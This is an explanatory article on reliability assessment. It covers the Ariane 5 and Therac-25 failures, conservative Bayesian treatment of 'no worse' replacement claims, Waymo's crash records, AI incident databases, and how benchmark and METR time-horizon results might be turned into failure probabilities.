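Suppose each unit has a 0.001 chance of a hardware failure during a flight, and the flight has a 0.0005 chance of triggering a fault in the shared software. With two units, the chance of losing both to hardware failures is 0.000001, but the chance of losing both to the software fault is still 0.0005, so adding a third unit would make almost no difference.

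A backup with different software could help if it did not fail on the same inputs. The board also recommended that guidance units keep sending their best estimates after an error instead of stopping.

### Therac-25 and the interlocks on earlier machines

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how AECL adapted the machine's software from an earlier machine, the Therac-6, and borrowed routines from another, the Therac-20. Both earlier machines had hardware interlocks that stopped the beam if something was wrong. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

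One of the faults occurred when an operator entered a prescription and then quickly corrected it. In 1986, this fault gave two patients fatal overdoses at a clinic in Tyler, Texas. One of them should have received 180 rads. AECL measured 25,000 rads when it reproduced the fault.

The Therac-20 had the same software fault. At a teaching centre in Chicago, fuses and breakers on a Therac-20 tripped up to three times a week whenever new students used it. After the Tyler accidents, the centre's physicist found that certain editing sequences triggered the fault, and that the machine's protective circuits then kept the beam from turning on. These circuits had prevented any injuries even though the software failed regularly.

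The Therac-20's injury record described the software and its interlocks together. Using it to judge the software alone would be like borrowing a pump's failure rate without checking whether the rate includes circuit breaker failures. The blown fuses were better evidence about the software, but nobody had counted them as software failures. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system in which software runs, so a module that was safe in one system is not necessarily safe in another. Hardware backups may also be less independent of the software than they look. In *The Therac-25*, written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson observes that software often controls the backups that remain.

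AECL's 1983 safety analysis used a fault tree that explicitly excluded any remaining programming errors. It gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ that it would select the wrong mode, without justifying either number. These figures appear to cover only hardware failures in the computer, so they did not account for faults carried over in the software.

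After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the failure. It changed the design of the switch and the software that read the switch, and told hospitals that the new arrangement was safer "by at least five orders of magnitude". Four of the six accidents happened after this change. Staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, later said the claim was one reason they did not believe their first injured patient had received an overdose.

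### What confidence in "no worse" guarantees

Claims that a replacement is at least as safe as what it replaces are common in regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval process for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French railway law requires that changes not reduce safety. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines what an assessor can conclude from such a claim when not certain that it is true.

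Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the old system meets a target, such as a probability of failure on demand below 0.001, and 90% confident that the new system is no worse than the old one. If both beliefs are right, the new system meets the target too. The first belief has a 5% chance of being wrong and the second a 10% chance. In the worst case, the two beliefs are never wrong together, so the probability that both are right is 100% − 5% − 10%, or 85%.

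Before anyone tests the new system, the two statements guarantee only 85% confidence that it meets the target. The real confidence could be higher, because the doubts may overlap or the new system may meet the target even if the old one does not. Assuming that the two beliefs are independent raises the figure only to 85.5%. A long record for the old system can reduce the 5% doubt about it almost to zero, but the guarantee is then still only about 90%.

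### Conservative Bayesian inference

To combine these beliefs with tests of the new system, an assessor would normally need a prior that covers every possible pair of failure probabilities for the two systems. Few people could justify such a prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the worst answer to the question being asked.

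In one example from Littlewood and colleagues, the assessor is 99% confident that the old system's failure probability is at most 0.001, and 90% confident that the new system is no worse. The assessor must then be at least 89% confident that the new system's failure probability is also at most 0.001. Before testing, the worst prior puts 89% of the probability at exactly 0.001 and the remaining 11% at 1, which means the new system fails on every demand. The mean failure probability is 0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1, or about 0.11.

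One success rules out a system that always fails. As tests accumulate, the 11% in the worst prior moves to lower failure probabilities, which are still high enough to raise the mean but low enough that the system has a reasonable chance of passing the tests. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the 11% is at a failure probability of about 0.002.

The table compares the results with those of an assessor who ignores the old system and starts from a uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities as equally likely.

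| Tests without a failure | Worst-case mean, 90% confident of "no worse" | Worst-case mean, 99% confident | Old system ignored, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.021 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0017 | 0.083 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |

The old system's record helps greatly when there are only ten tests, but by 1,000 tests it adds nothing. The worst-case mean then stays at 0.001 however many tests the new system passes, because the assessor has never said that the old system might be better than 0.001, or that the new one might be better than the old. Both could therefore have a failure probability of exactly 0.001, and a long run without failures cannot completely rule this out.

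This floor is the paper's main result for an assessor who has only a confidence bound on the old system. It disappears if the assessor can justify some probability that the old system never fails. If that probability is 50% and the assessor's other beliefs are unchanged, the worst-case mean falls to 0.000037 after 10,000 tests. Such an assumption may be reasonable for a small reactor protection program that engineers can check thoroughly, but it would be hard to defend for a language model, whose developers already know of prompts on which it fails.

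The floor also falls, or disappears, if the assessor can state a full distribution for the old system's failure probability. Littlewood and colleagues show that using this distribution as the prior for the new system is too optimistic once testing begins, even if the new system is certain to be no worse. For the old system, the next table uses a beta distribution with parameters 0.9 and 900, which has a mean of about 0.001.

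| Tests without a failure | Mean from the shortcut | Worst-case mean, certain of "no worse" | Worst-case mean, 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00047 | 0.00050 | 0.00065 |
| 10,000 | 0.000083 | 0.00014 | 0.00024 |
| 100,000 | 0.0000089 | 0.000026 | 0.00011 |

After 100,000 tests, the shortcut gives about a third of the worst-case mean even when the new system is certain to be no worse, and about a thirteenth when confidence in "no worse" is 90%. The estimates differ because "no worse" does not specify how much better the new system is. Failure-free tests quickly rule out a very unreliable system, but they rule out less if the new system is slightly better than that in each of the unreliable cases, so the estimate stays higher.

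Littlewood and colleagues accept that the worst-case results may be too pessimistic to use directly, and suggest comparing them with a more optimistic estimate to see how strong that estimate's assumptions are. They also say they know of no case in which anyone had put a number on their confidence that a replacement was no worse.

### "Proven in use" arguments

A "proven in use" argument applies a product's record to the same product under new conditions. The international safety standard IEC 61508 accepts such evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical to those in the record. Ariane 5 would not have met this rule. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) argue in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that the rule discards useful evidence, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. They use the same mathematics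 for a new system as for a new environment. In both cases, the assessor has a record from situation A and some confidence that situation B is no worse.

In one of their examples, a company has tested a driverless car in one city and wants to use it in another. The company wants to show with 95% confidence that the car causes no more than one fatal accident per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers in the US. Before any driving, it is 90% confident that the car achieves one per 10 billion miles in each city. With no information from the first city, it would need to drive about 75 million miles in the second without a fatal accident.

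If the company is also 95% confident that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the formula that Salako and colleagues derive gives these requirements:

| Miles without a fatal accident in the first city | Miles needed in the second city |
|---|---|
| 0 | 81 million |
| 100 million | 44 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

A moderate record in the first city greatly reduces the driving needed in the second, but a very long one increases it because the company has left a 5% chance that the car is less safe in the second city. In the worst case, this 5% describes a car that is almost perfect in the first city and only just fails the requirement in the second. Ten billion safe miles in the first city are stronger evidence for such a car than for one that meets the company's goal in both.

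Salako and colleagues expect readers to find such a belief unreasonable. But the company has stated nothing that rules it out, so they advise looking for further evidence that does, or for an error in how the company turned its evidence into numbers. They warn against choosing whichever statement of the beliefs gives the best result.

### How much testing can show on its own

An assessor who does not want to rely on the old system can use tests of the new one alone. If the new system passes n independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure probability per demand is about 3/n. This corresponds to the limit of 3/t on the failure rate after t hours without a failure. If the failure probability is p, the chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small, which falls to 5% when np is about 3.

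About 3,000 tests without a failure are needed to support an upper limit of 0.001 on the probability of failure per test. The Therac-25 would have needed about 750 million treatments without selecting the wrong mode to support AECL's figure of 4 × 10⁻⁹ for that failure. The Tyler clinic had treated a little over 500 patients without a serious accident before two patients received fatal overdoses within three weeks. That earlier record supports an upper limit of only about 1 in 170 per patient.

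The 3/n limit holds only if the tests follow the operational profile and the system does not change between them. A million tests on Ariane 4's trajectory would have met the first condition for Ariane 4 but not for Ariane 5. If one test fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n. In safety-critical work, engineers usually fix the fault and start the assessment again, because the earlier successes were on a different version.

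Testing the new system alone can also require fewer successful tests than a cautious argument from the old system's record. With the beta distribution above and 90% confidence in "no worse", Littlewood and colleagues need 100,000 tests without failure to reach a worst-case mean failure probability of 0.000114. Without the old record, about 40,000 such tests would support the same figure as a 99% upper confidence limit. A mean and a confidence limit are slightly different measures, but the comparison shows that a doubtful claim of "no worse" may not reduce the testing needed.

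### What could justify "no worse" for a retrained model

Salako and colleagues list six situations that could support a claim of improvement. Several of them provide much weaker support for a retrained language model than for conventional software.

The most familiar reason to believe that a replacement is no worse is that it fixes known defects. A programmer who corrects a fault in ordinary code may change only a few lines and can often show that most of the program is unaffected. Some fixes still introduce new faults, and Salako and colleagues would base the remaining doubt on how often similar fixes have made reliability worse. Retraining, by contrast, can change a model's behaviour on any input. A developer may confirm that the new model no longer fails on 500 known bad prompts, but this is little evidence about prompts that the old model handled correctly.

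The case for "no worse" is stronger if the developer leaves the model unchanged and adds a filter that can only block answers. The new system's harmful answers are then a subset of the old one's. This argument covers only harmful answers, since the filter may also block useful ones. The argument fails if the developer also retrains the model or removes another safeguard that the filter seems to make unnecessary.

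A better development process can also support the claim, but only as a statement about what the process usually produces. If a developer has retrained its model 20 times and the failure rate rose twice, the developer can be roughly 90% confident that the next model will be no worse, provided the next change is similar in kind and size. Measurements of successive language models could provide such a record. The developer would need a separate record for each type of failure, because a model may give dangerous advice less often than its predecessor but invent facts more often.

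Stress testing is another possibility. If the test contains a larger share of the types of prompt on which the model is likely to fail, the model should fail more often in the test than in use. The prompts within each type must still resemble those from real users. After retraining, the developer also has to check again which types are difficult, because these may have changed.

Comparing both models on the same prompts seems the most direct approach, but it requires many responses when failures are rare. Suppose the old model fails once in 100,000 responses and the new one twice. In 300,000 responses from each, the old model would be expected to fail about three times and the new one six. If the two models were equally reliable and produced nine failures between them, the new one would have at least six of them about a quarter of the time, so the test would probably miss a doubling of the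 failure rate. If none of the new model's 300,000 responses failed, they would support an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 on its failure rate without any comparison. A developer who uses the comparison to justify "no worse" also cannot count the same responses again as separate tests of the new model.

A new model may also attract new uses, so the developer may need one claim about the model and another about its operational profile. With 95% confidence in the old record and 90% in each of these claims, the guaranteed confidence is 75%. Doubts also add up across releases. If a developer tests one model to 95% confidence and then replaces it four times, with 90% confidence each time that the new one is no worse, the guaranteed confidence in the latest model is only 55%, even if the conditions of use never change. Testing the latest model directly avoids this problem, but the developer then has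 to collect enough failure-free responses from that model alone.

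## Incident records of driverless cars and other AI systems

Testing only the latest version of a system requires a lot of exposure, and few AI developers publish how much their systems have had. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes both its crashes and its miles. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. These figures allow a rough check of how well the record from earlier software and other cities matched later results.

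### What US operators have to report

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. A company must report any physical contact that causes, or allegedly causes, property damage, injury or death. It does not have to report miles driven, as ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* points out. The federal data therefore cover every operator's crashes but lack the miles needed to calculate crash rates. Waymo's miles are public only because the company discloses them voluntarily.

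Human drivers report far fewer minor crashes than driverless-car companies do. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. According to ConsumerAffairs, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reviewed 736 federal reports of automated-vehicle crashes and estimated that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of the crashes. Comparing all 736 with police records of human drivers' crashes would therefore make automated vehicles look about 4.5 times worse than a like-for-like comparison would.

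Crash rates also depend on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's own record counts its crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the rate of 1.9 would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

### Waymo's crashes and the human benchmark

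Waymo estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had if they had driven the same distance in the same areas as its cars. The table gives the results for crashes in which anyone reported an injury, whoever was at fault. The intervals are calculated from Waymo's crash counts, assuming the human estimate is exact.

| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
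|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90% to 99.7% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63% to 92% |
| Serious injury or death, all types | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

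The estimate for human drivers is the less certain side of the comparison. Waymo bases it on police records and traffic counts, then raises the injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA thinks drivers never report. Without that correction, the overall reduction would be about 74%. For crashes in which an airbag inflated, the reduction is also 82%, without any such correction. The comparison does not adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night.

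The serious-injury figure is based on only three crashes. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and lists a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. Two more serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%. For deaths alone, Waymo says it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison. Even with no deaths, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit on the death rate of about 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the human rate.

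*Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot, 2026) reports an independent IIHS comparison based on about 50 million driverless miles in four cities. Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. This agreement supports Waymo's human benchmark more than its crash counts, because the IIHS also relied on Waymo's crash reports and mileage.

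The city results agree less well. The IIHS found Waymo's crash rate 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the IIHS had little data. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 84% fewer in Austin. The IIHS city figures include crashes without injuries and cover far fewer miles. Waymo also adjusts its human benchmark to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be denser and more dangerous.

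### Whether the record carried over to later software

Waymo's total combines all its software and hardware releases. Waymo says that splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each group for firm conclusions, and that recent miles make up most of the total. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) gives a total of 170.7 million miles through the end of 2025, so about 37% of the miles in Waymo's total were driven in the first half of 2026.

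A bad release can still go unnoticed in a cumulative total. Waymo's June 2026 update covered just over 220 million miles to the end of March, which leaves about 50 million for the following quarter. If the injury crash rate had doubled in that quarter, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%.

It is also difficult to judge one software release on its own record. Early in 2026, Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At Waymo's average injury-crash rate, a release that ran on the whole fleet for one week would have about three injury crashes. A release with twice that crash rate would still have about a one in five chance of having three or fewer.

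Over longer periods, earlier results have predicted later ones well. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a peer-reviewed study of the first 7.1 million miles, which found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. According to Waymo, a second study, at 56.7 million miles, found reductions of 92% in crashes with pedestrians, 82% in crashes with cyclists and 96% in crashes at intersections. At 271.3 million miles, the reductions are 82% overall, and 93%, 86% and 96% for those three types. The first 7.1 million miles are less than 3% of that total, so the later overall figure is almost independent of the earlier one. A forecast that later software would do as well as earlier software would have been nearly right, though slightly pessimistic.

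The crash record alone does not justify a new release. Waymo tests each candidate against its own acceptance criteria and can hold back one that fails, so the steady figures come from releases that passed. A developer with weaker testing could not expect the same stability.

### Carrying the record to another city

Waymo's figures for five cities can be used to test how well data from some cities predict crashes in another. The table below compares each city's injury crashes with two predictions based on the other four cities. The first assumes the same number of crashes per mile as in those cities, and the second assumes the same percentage reduction from the local human crash rate.

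| City | Million miles | Injury crashes | Predicted from crashes per mile | Predicted from percentage reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 52 | 67 | 28 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 55 | 56 | 150 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 58 | 41 | 24 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 11 | 14 | 12 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 7 | 6 | 10 |

Waymo's crash rate per mile transferred fairly well between cities. If all five cities had the same underlying rate, chance would produce differences at least this large nearly one time in five. Waymo's percentage reduction in crashes relative to human drivers was a much worse predictor, overestimating San Francisco's crashes almost threefold and underestimating those in Los Angeles by more than half. Human injury crash rates differ more than threefold between these cities, from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's range only from 0.52 to 0.86.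 Waymo advertises the percentage reduction, so people are likely to apply it to new cities, where it may predict crashes poorly.

Jang reached a compatible result with a formal model of 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four cities. The model estimates each city's crash rate as a weighted average of the city's own record and a figure based on the other data. The city's own record had a weight between 0.12 and 0.46, so the other data made up more than half of every estimate. Pooling gave much better predictions than treating each city separately. Jang also trained a measure of how similar cities are, using roads, population and crashes by human drivers, but calculated that it would take about 12 cities to detect its advantage.

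Records from several cities provide little evidence about conditions that are missing from all of them. The five cities in Waymo's comparison get little snow, and in July 2026 Waymo announced that it would soon begin driving without a human in Denver. It had also begun testing its sixth-generation system on a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board. The older miles provide little evidence about how the new sensors and vehicle will behave together on an icy road.

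Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, because it covers only surface streets. In May 2026 the company paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars dealt with construction sites. Federal data showed no Waymo incidents related to freeway construction in Phoenix, according to the news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. As with Ariane 5, a longer record under the old conditions would not have revealed the problem, but this time the operator acted before such a crash appeared in the Phoenix record.

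### How much weight an old release deserves

Suppose an old software release had 10 crashes in 50 million miles, and its replacement has had 2 crashes in 2 million. The analyst starts from a gamma prior with shape 0.5 and no miles, then adds the old release's crashes and miles, both multiplied by a weight w between 0 and 1, and the new release's crashes and miles in full. The estimate for the new release, in crashes per million miles, is (0.5 + 10w + 2) / (50w + 2).

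| Treatment of the old record | Calculation | Estimate | Middle 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 2.5 / 2 | 1.25 | 0.29 to 2.8 |
| Counted at one tenth | 3.5 / 7 | 0.50 | 0.15 to 1.0 |
| Counted in full | 12.5 / 52 | 0.24 | 0.14 to 0.36 |

The choice of weight changes the estimate fivefold. Full weight also gives the narrowest range, which excludes the new release's observed rate of 1.0.

The new crashes are not enough to determine how much weight to give the old record. If the old record counts in full, the chance of two or more crashes in 2 million miles is about 7%. If it counts at one tenth, the chance is about 14%. Exactly two crashes are only about 1.6 times as likely at the lower weight as at full weight. The analyst therefore needs other evidence to choose the weight, and should choose it before seeing the new crashes, because a developer who chose it afterwards could pick the weight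 that gives an estimate of 0.24 rather than 1.25.

The best evidence for choosing the weight would be how much crash rates changed between earlier releases. For a gamma distribution with shape a, the standard deviation divided by the mean is 1/√a. If rates have typically moved by about 50% from one release to the next, an old record should count for no more than about 1/0.5², or 4, crashes, however long it is. The old record in the example has only 10 crashes, and the uncertainty this adds lowers the count to 1/(1/10 + 1/4), or about 2.9 crashes. This gives a weight of about 0.29 and an estimate of about 0.33. If the old release had 100 crashes in 500 million miles, its weight would fall to about 4%. A fixed weight such as one tenth would give a very long record too much influence.

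Outsiders cannot apply this method to Waymo because the company breaks down its published miles by location but not by software release. Jang's model includes a term for each software version, since every release may change the risk, but the analyst must assume in advance how large these changes are likely to be. Jang first used a common default, which gave ranges for new cities that spanned several orders of magnitude. Jang then chose a narrower assumption, so the resulting estimates partly reflect that choice.

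A weight can also come from comparing conditions of use. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) give the example of a car that has driven safely through the winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. Difficult situations, such as rain in the dark, make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. They take this as grounds for 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. They also assume 80% confidence that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 driving situations in each season, and then apply the worst-case method of Littlewood and colleagues.

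In this example, 1,000 winter situations without a failure count as much as about 120 in summer, or roughly one eighth each. The benefit soon levels off. After 200 failure-free summer situations, the guaranteed confidence that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 situations is 84.4% with no winter record and 89.9% with 1,000 winter situations. The step from 14% and 9% to a confidence of 90% is a judgement. The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same, and the paper leaves updates to future work.

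Different kinds of crash may deserve different weights. Crashes in which another driver hits a stopped taxi from behind depend partly on that driver, whose behavior a software release doesn't change. Crashes in which the taxi misjudges a cyclist depend much more on the software.

### Borrowed figures for a driverless car's parts

Analysts who build a fault tree for a driverless car need to know how likely each sensor and program is to fail, and the published figures are poor. In *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving*, Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues (2023) traced the sources of a list compiled in 2017 for such a tree. The list's failure probability for radar came from a 1954 publication. Its figures for cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, came from a study that described its own values as arbitrary. A later study converted the list's probabilities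 into hourly rates by assuming that they covered ten years.

Richter and colleagues propose replacements that also have problems. They calculate 0.114 failures per hour for a pedestrian detector that was 99.16% accurate over 8,000 video frames, or 267 seconds. Their formula treats 99.16% as the chance of getting through the whole recording without an error. If the accuracy is per frame, as such scores usually are, the detector got about 67 frames wrong, or about 900 an hour. Many of those errors would last only a frame or two and do no harm, so neither figure is the rate at which a car would miss a pedestrian.

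Richter and colleagues also use California's records of disengagements, in which a test driver or the system ends automated driving. In the 2021 report, test drivers initiated 1,138 of the 1,229 disengagements that involved perception. A careful driver takes over before anyone can tell whether the car would have crashed, so a failure rate based on these events depends on how cautious the drivers are as well as how good the software is.

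### AI incident databases without exposure

For most other AI systems, the public record consists of incident reports. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm, many of them press articles, and groups them by event. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that gathers incidents from the news. MIT's AI Incident Tracker classifies events from the AI Incident Database by type and severity, so the tracker and the database can't independently confirm each other.

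None of the three databases records how often people used the systems involved. The number of reports is the product of the amount of use, the failure rate and the share of failures that reach the database, so the same count can result from different failure rates. Suppose that reports about chatbots double in a year while use triples. If the share of failures reported rises by half because journalists have become more interested, the failure rate has fallen by more than half. If the share halves because such stories are no longer news, the failure rate has risen by a third.

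Selective reporting also distorts comparisons between types of failure. A chatbot that gives one person dangerous advice may make headlines, while a screening program may wrongly reject thousands of job applicants without any of them knowing about the error. Famous products attract more coverage than obscure ones, and several articles about one event can be mistaken for several events.

It is often uncertain whether an AI system contributed to an incident, even when the facts are clear. In September 2025 a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo taxi, fell into the road and died after another car struck him and drove off. Waymo's method counts crashes regardless of fault for both its own cars and human drivers, which keeps the comparison fair. An incident database has no record of similar events without AI. If a person comes to harm after months of talking to a chatbot, editors have to decide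 whether the chatbot contributed, and they may disagree.

*News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis* (Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2026) shows the difficulty of deriving probabilities from such records. The researchers used a small language model to extract the system, the hazard and the people affected from news items in the OECD's archive. They had compared three such models on 100 hand-labelled items. Their program then assigns each case to one of the four risk levels in the EU's AI Act and calculates how often each level occurs.

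For facial recognition, the program gives probabilities of 0.333 for unacceptable risk, 0.167 for high, 0.167 for limited and 0.333 for minimal. These are shares of news items, so they reflect what journalists wrote about rather than the chance that a facial recognition system will cause harm. The fractions could come from as few as six items. An example rule in the program flags any system whose unacceptable share reaches 30%. With six items, one more story about a harmless use would lower the share to 29% and remove the flag, although the technology would be no safer. Fumagalli and colleagues present the program as a proof of concept and acknowledge that a small or biased set of news stories could distort its results.

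*Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, an opinion post on the OECD's site, proposes measuring the average time between failures of AI systems. It acknowledges that this would require an agreed definition of an incident and shared data on failures. Calculating the average would also require operating time or some other measure of use, which usually only the companies that run the systems have.

### What incident reports can still supply

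A single well-documented report can show that a failure is possible, which matters most where nobody has a full list of failure modes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is usually the case for general-purpose AI. Reported causes need careful reading. The OECD post classifies the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car struck a pedestrian in Arizona as a random failure, but also attributes it to a lack of training on people who cross the road outside marked crossings. Such a fault would probably recur in the same situation, so an engineer should look for that situation rather than wait for an average failure rate to emerge.

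Reports can also show how the mix of failures differs between systems, but these shares cannot replace failure rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the types of crashes that automated and human-driven vehicles have. It does not use mileage, so it can include every company that files federal reports. Waymo's figures show how shares can mislead. Waymo had about half as many rear-end injury crashes per mile as expected from human drivers, yet these made up 48% of its injury crashes, compared with 17% of those expected from human drivers.

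Confirmed incidents give a lower limit on the observed failure rate if exposure has a known upper limit. For example, 20 confirmed failures in at most 1 billion conversations mean that at least one conversation in 50 million failed, provided that the 20 are separate events and the system caused them. Unreported failures can only raise this rate.

The same reasoning allows a one-sided check on a forecast. Suppose a developer predicts one serious failure per 100 million conversations, and its system then handles 500 million, so we would expect five failures. If an incident database contains 15 confirmed failures, the forecast is almost certainly too low, because the chance of 15 or more would be about 0.0002 if the forecast were right and failures were independent. If the database contains only two, the forecast could be right, too high or far too low, depending on how many failures went unreported.

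## Turning benchmark scores into failure probabilities

Benchmarks record exposure, the number of tasks attempted, which incident databases lack. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring the answers, so a model that fails 50 of 1,000 tasks has a failure rate of 5% on that benchmark. But an assessor needs the failure rate on the tasks that users will bring. To estimate it, assessors can reweight the benchmark's results to match the expected use, extrapolate from how success falls as tasks get longer, or ask experts what a score implies about events outside the test.

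### Reweighting by the operational profile

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 tasks and sorts them into easy and hard. Hard tasks make up 10% of the test but 40% of user requests.

| Type of task | Tasks in the test | Failures | Failure rate | Share of test | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 18 | 2% | 90% | 60% |
| Hard | 100 | 32 | 32% | 10% | 40% |

On the test, the failure rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32%, or 5%. In use it is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 32%, or 14%.

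Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because the result then depends mostly on the 100 hard tasks. The 95% interval is roughly 4% to 6% for the test and 10% to 18% for use. If the developer had known the operational profile beforehand and made about 690 of the 1,000 tasks hard, the interval for use would have been less than half as wide.

The estimate also depends on how finely the developer sorts the tasks. Suppose that half of the hard tasks involve long documents and account for 30 of the 32 failures. The failure rate is then 60% on hard tasks with long documents and 4% on the other hard tasks. If 90% of users' hard tasks involve long documents, the failure rate in use is about 23%, not the 14% the developer would estimate by sorting only by difficulty.

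Weighting cannot correct for tasks that are missing from the benchmark. If the estimated failure rate is 14% and 5% of use consists of missing tasks, the actual rate could be anywhere from 13.3% (if the model never fails on them) to 18.3% (if it always does). That range may be tolerable for an estimate of 14%, but a benchmark with this gap cannot support a claim of one failure in 10,000, because the share of use it leaves untested is 500 times the target failure rate.

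### Sharing data between AI models

Sorting tasks more finely leaves fewer in each group, and tests in which a model works for hours with software tools are expensive to repeat. Hierarchical Bayesian models deal with small groups by letting them borrow from each other, much as a population variability distribution lets one nuclear plant borrow from others. The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES framework fits models of this kind to AI test results. A simple version is:

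log(p / (1 − p)) = overall level + effect of the AI model + effect of the task type

Here p is the chance of failure. The effects of the individual AI models come from a common distribution, and the analyst estimates its width from the data. As with releases of driving software, the earlier models' record gets more weight if those models differed less from one another.

Suppose that a new model fails two of 20 hard tasks, or 10%. Earlier models failed 30% of hard tasks on average, and the spread in their failure rates justifies giving that average as much weight as results from 20 tasks. This corresponds to a beta prior with parameters 6 and 14. The updated estimate for hard tasks is (6 + 2) / (20 + 20), or 20%. If the failure rate on easy tasks is still 2%, the estimated failure rate in use is 9.2%, compared with 5.2% if the developer used only the new model's results.

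Either figure could be closer to the truth. Under the prior, the probability of two or fewer failures in 20 is about 10%, so the results don't clearly contradict it. But AI models have been improving, so an average over earlier ones is likely to be out of date, like the old figures for valves and diesel generators. An analyst can add a term for release date, which replaces the assumption that models are alike with an assumption that the trend will continue. Sharing data across models also doesn't correct for a faulty task, because the fault affects every model.

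### Extrapolating from task length

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, summarises a model's results by relating success to task length. Length here means the time that a skilled person needs, not the time that the model takes. METR fits a logistic curve, which can be written as:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

In this formula, p(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR calls h the 50% time horizon. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

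Few people would accept a component that fails one time in five, so it is tempting to read the curve further up. If h is exactly 16 hours, the two points give a k of about 0.845. For 99% success, (t/h)^k must equal 1/99, which gives a task length of about 4 minutes. This is arithmetic beyond the data, not a METR result, and small changes in the assumptions move it a long way:

| Chance of success | Logistic curve, h = 16 hours | Logistic curve, h = 32 hours | Normal curve, h = 16 hours |
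|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 32 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 h 6 min | 3 h 6 min | 3 h 6 min |
| 95% | 29 min | 13 min | 39 min |
| 99% | 4 min | 50 seconds | 10 min |
| 99.9% | 16 seconds | 1 second | 2 min |

The second column matters because METR gives 16 hours only as a minimum and considers measurements above that unreliable with its current tasks. If the true 50% horizon is 32 hours and the 80% horizon stays the same, the curve is flatter and the 99% horizon falls to less than a minute. A model that does better on long tasks would then appear to do worse on short ones, although nobody has observed it failing short tasks more often.

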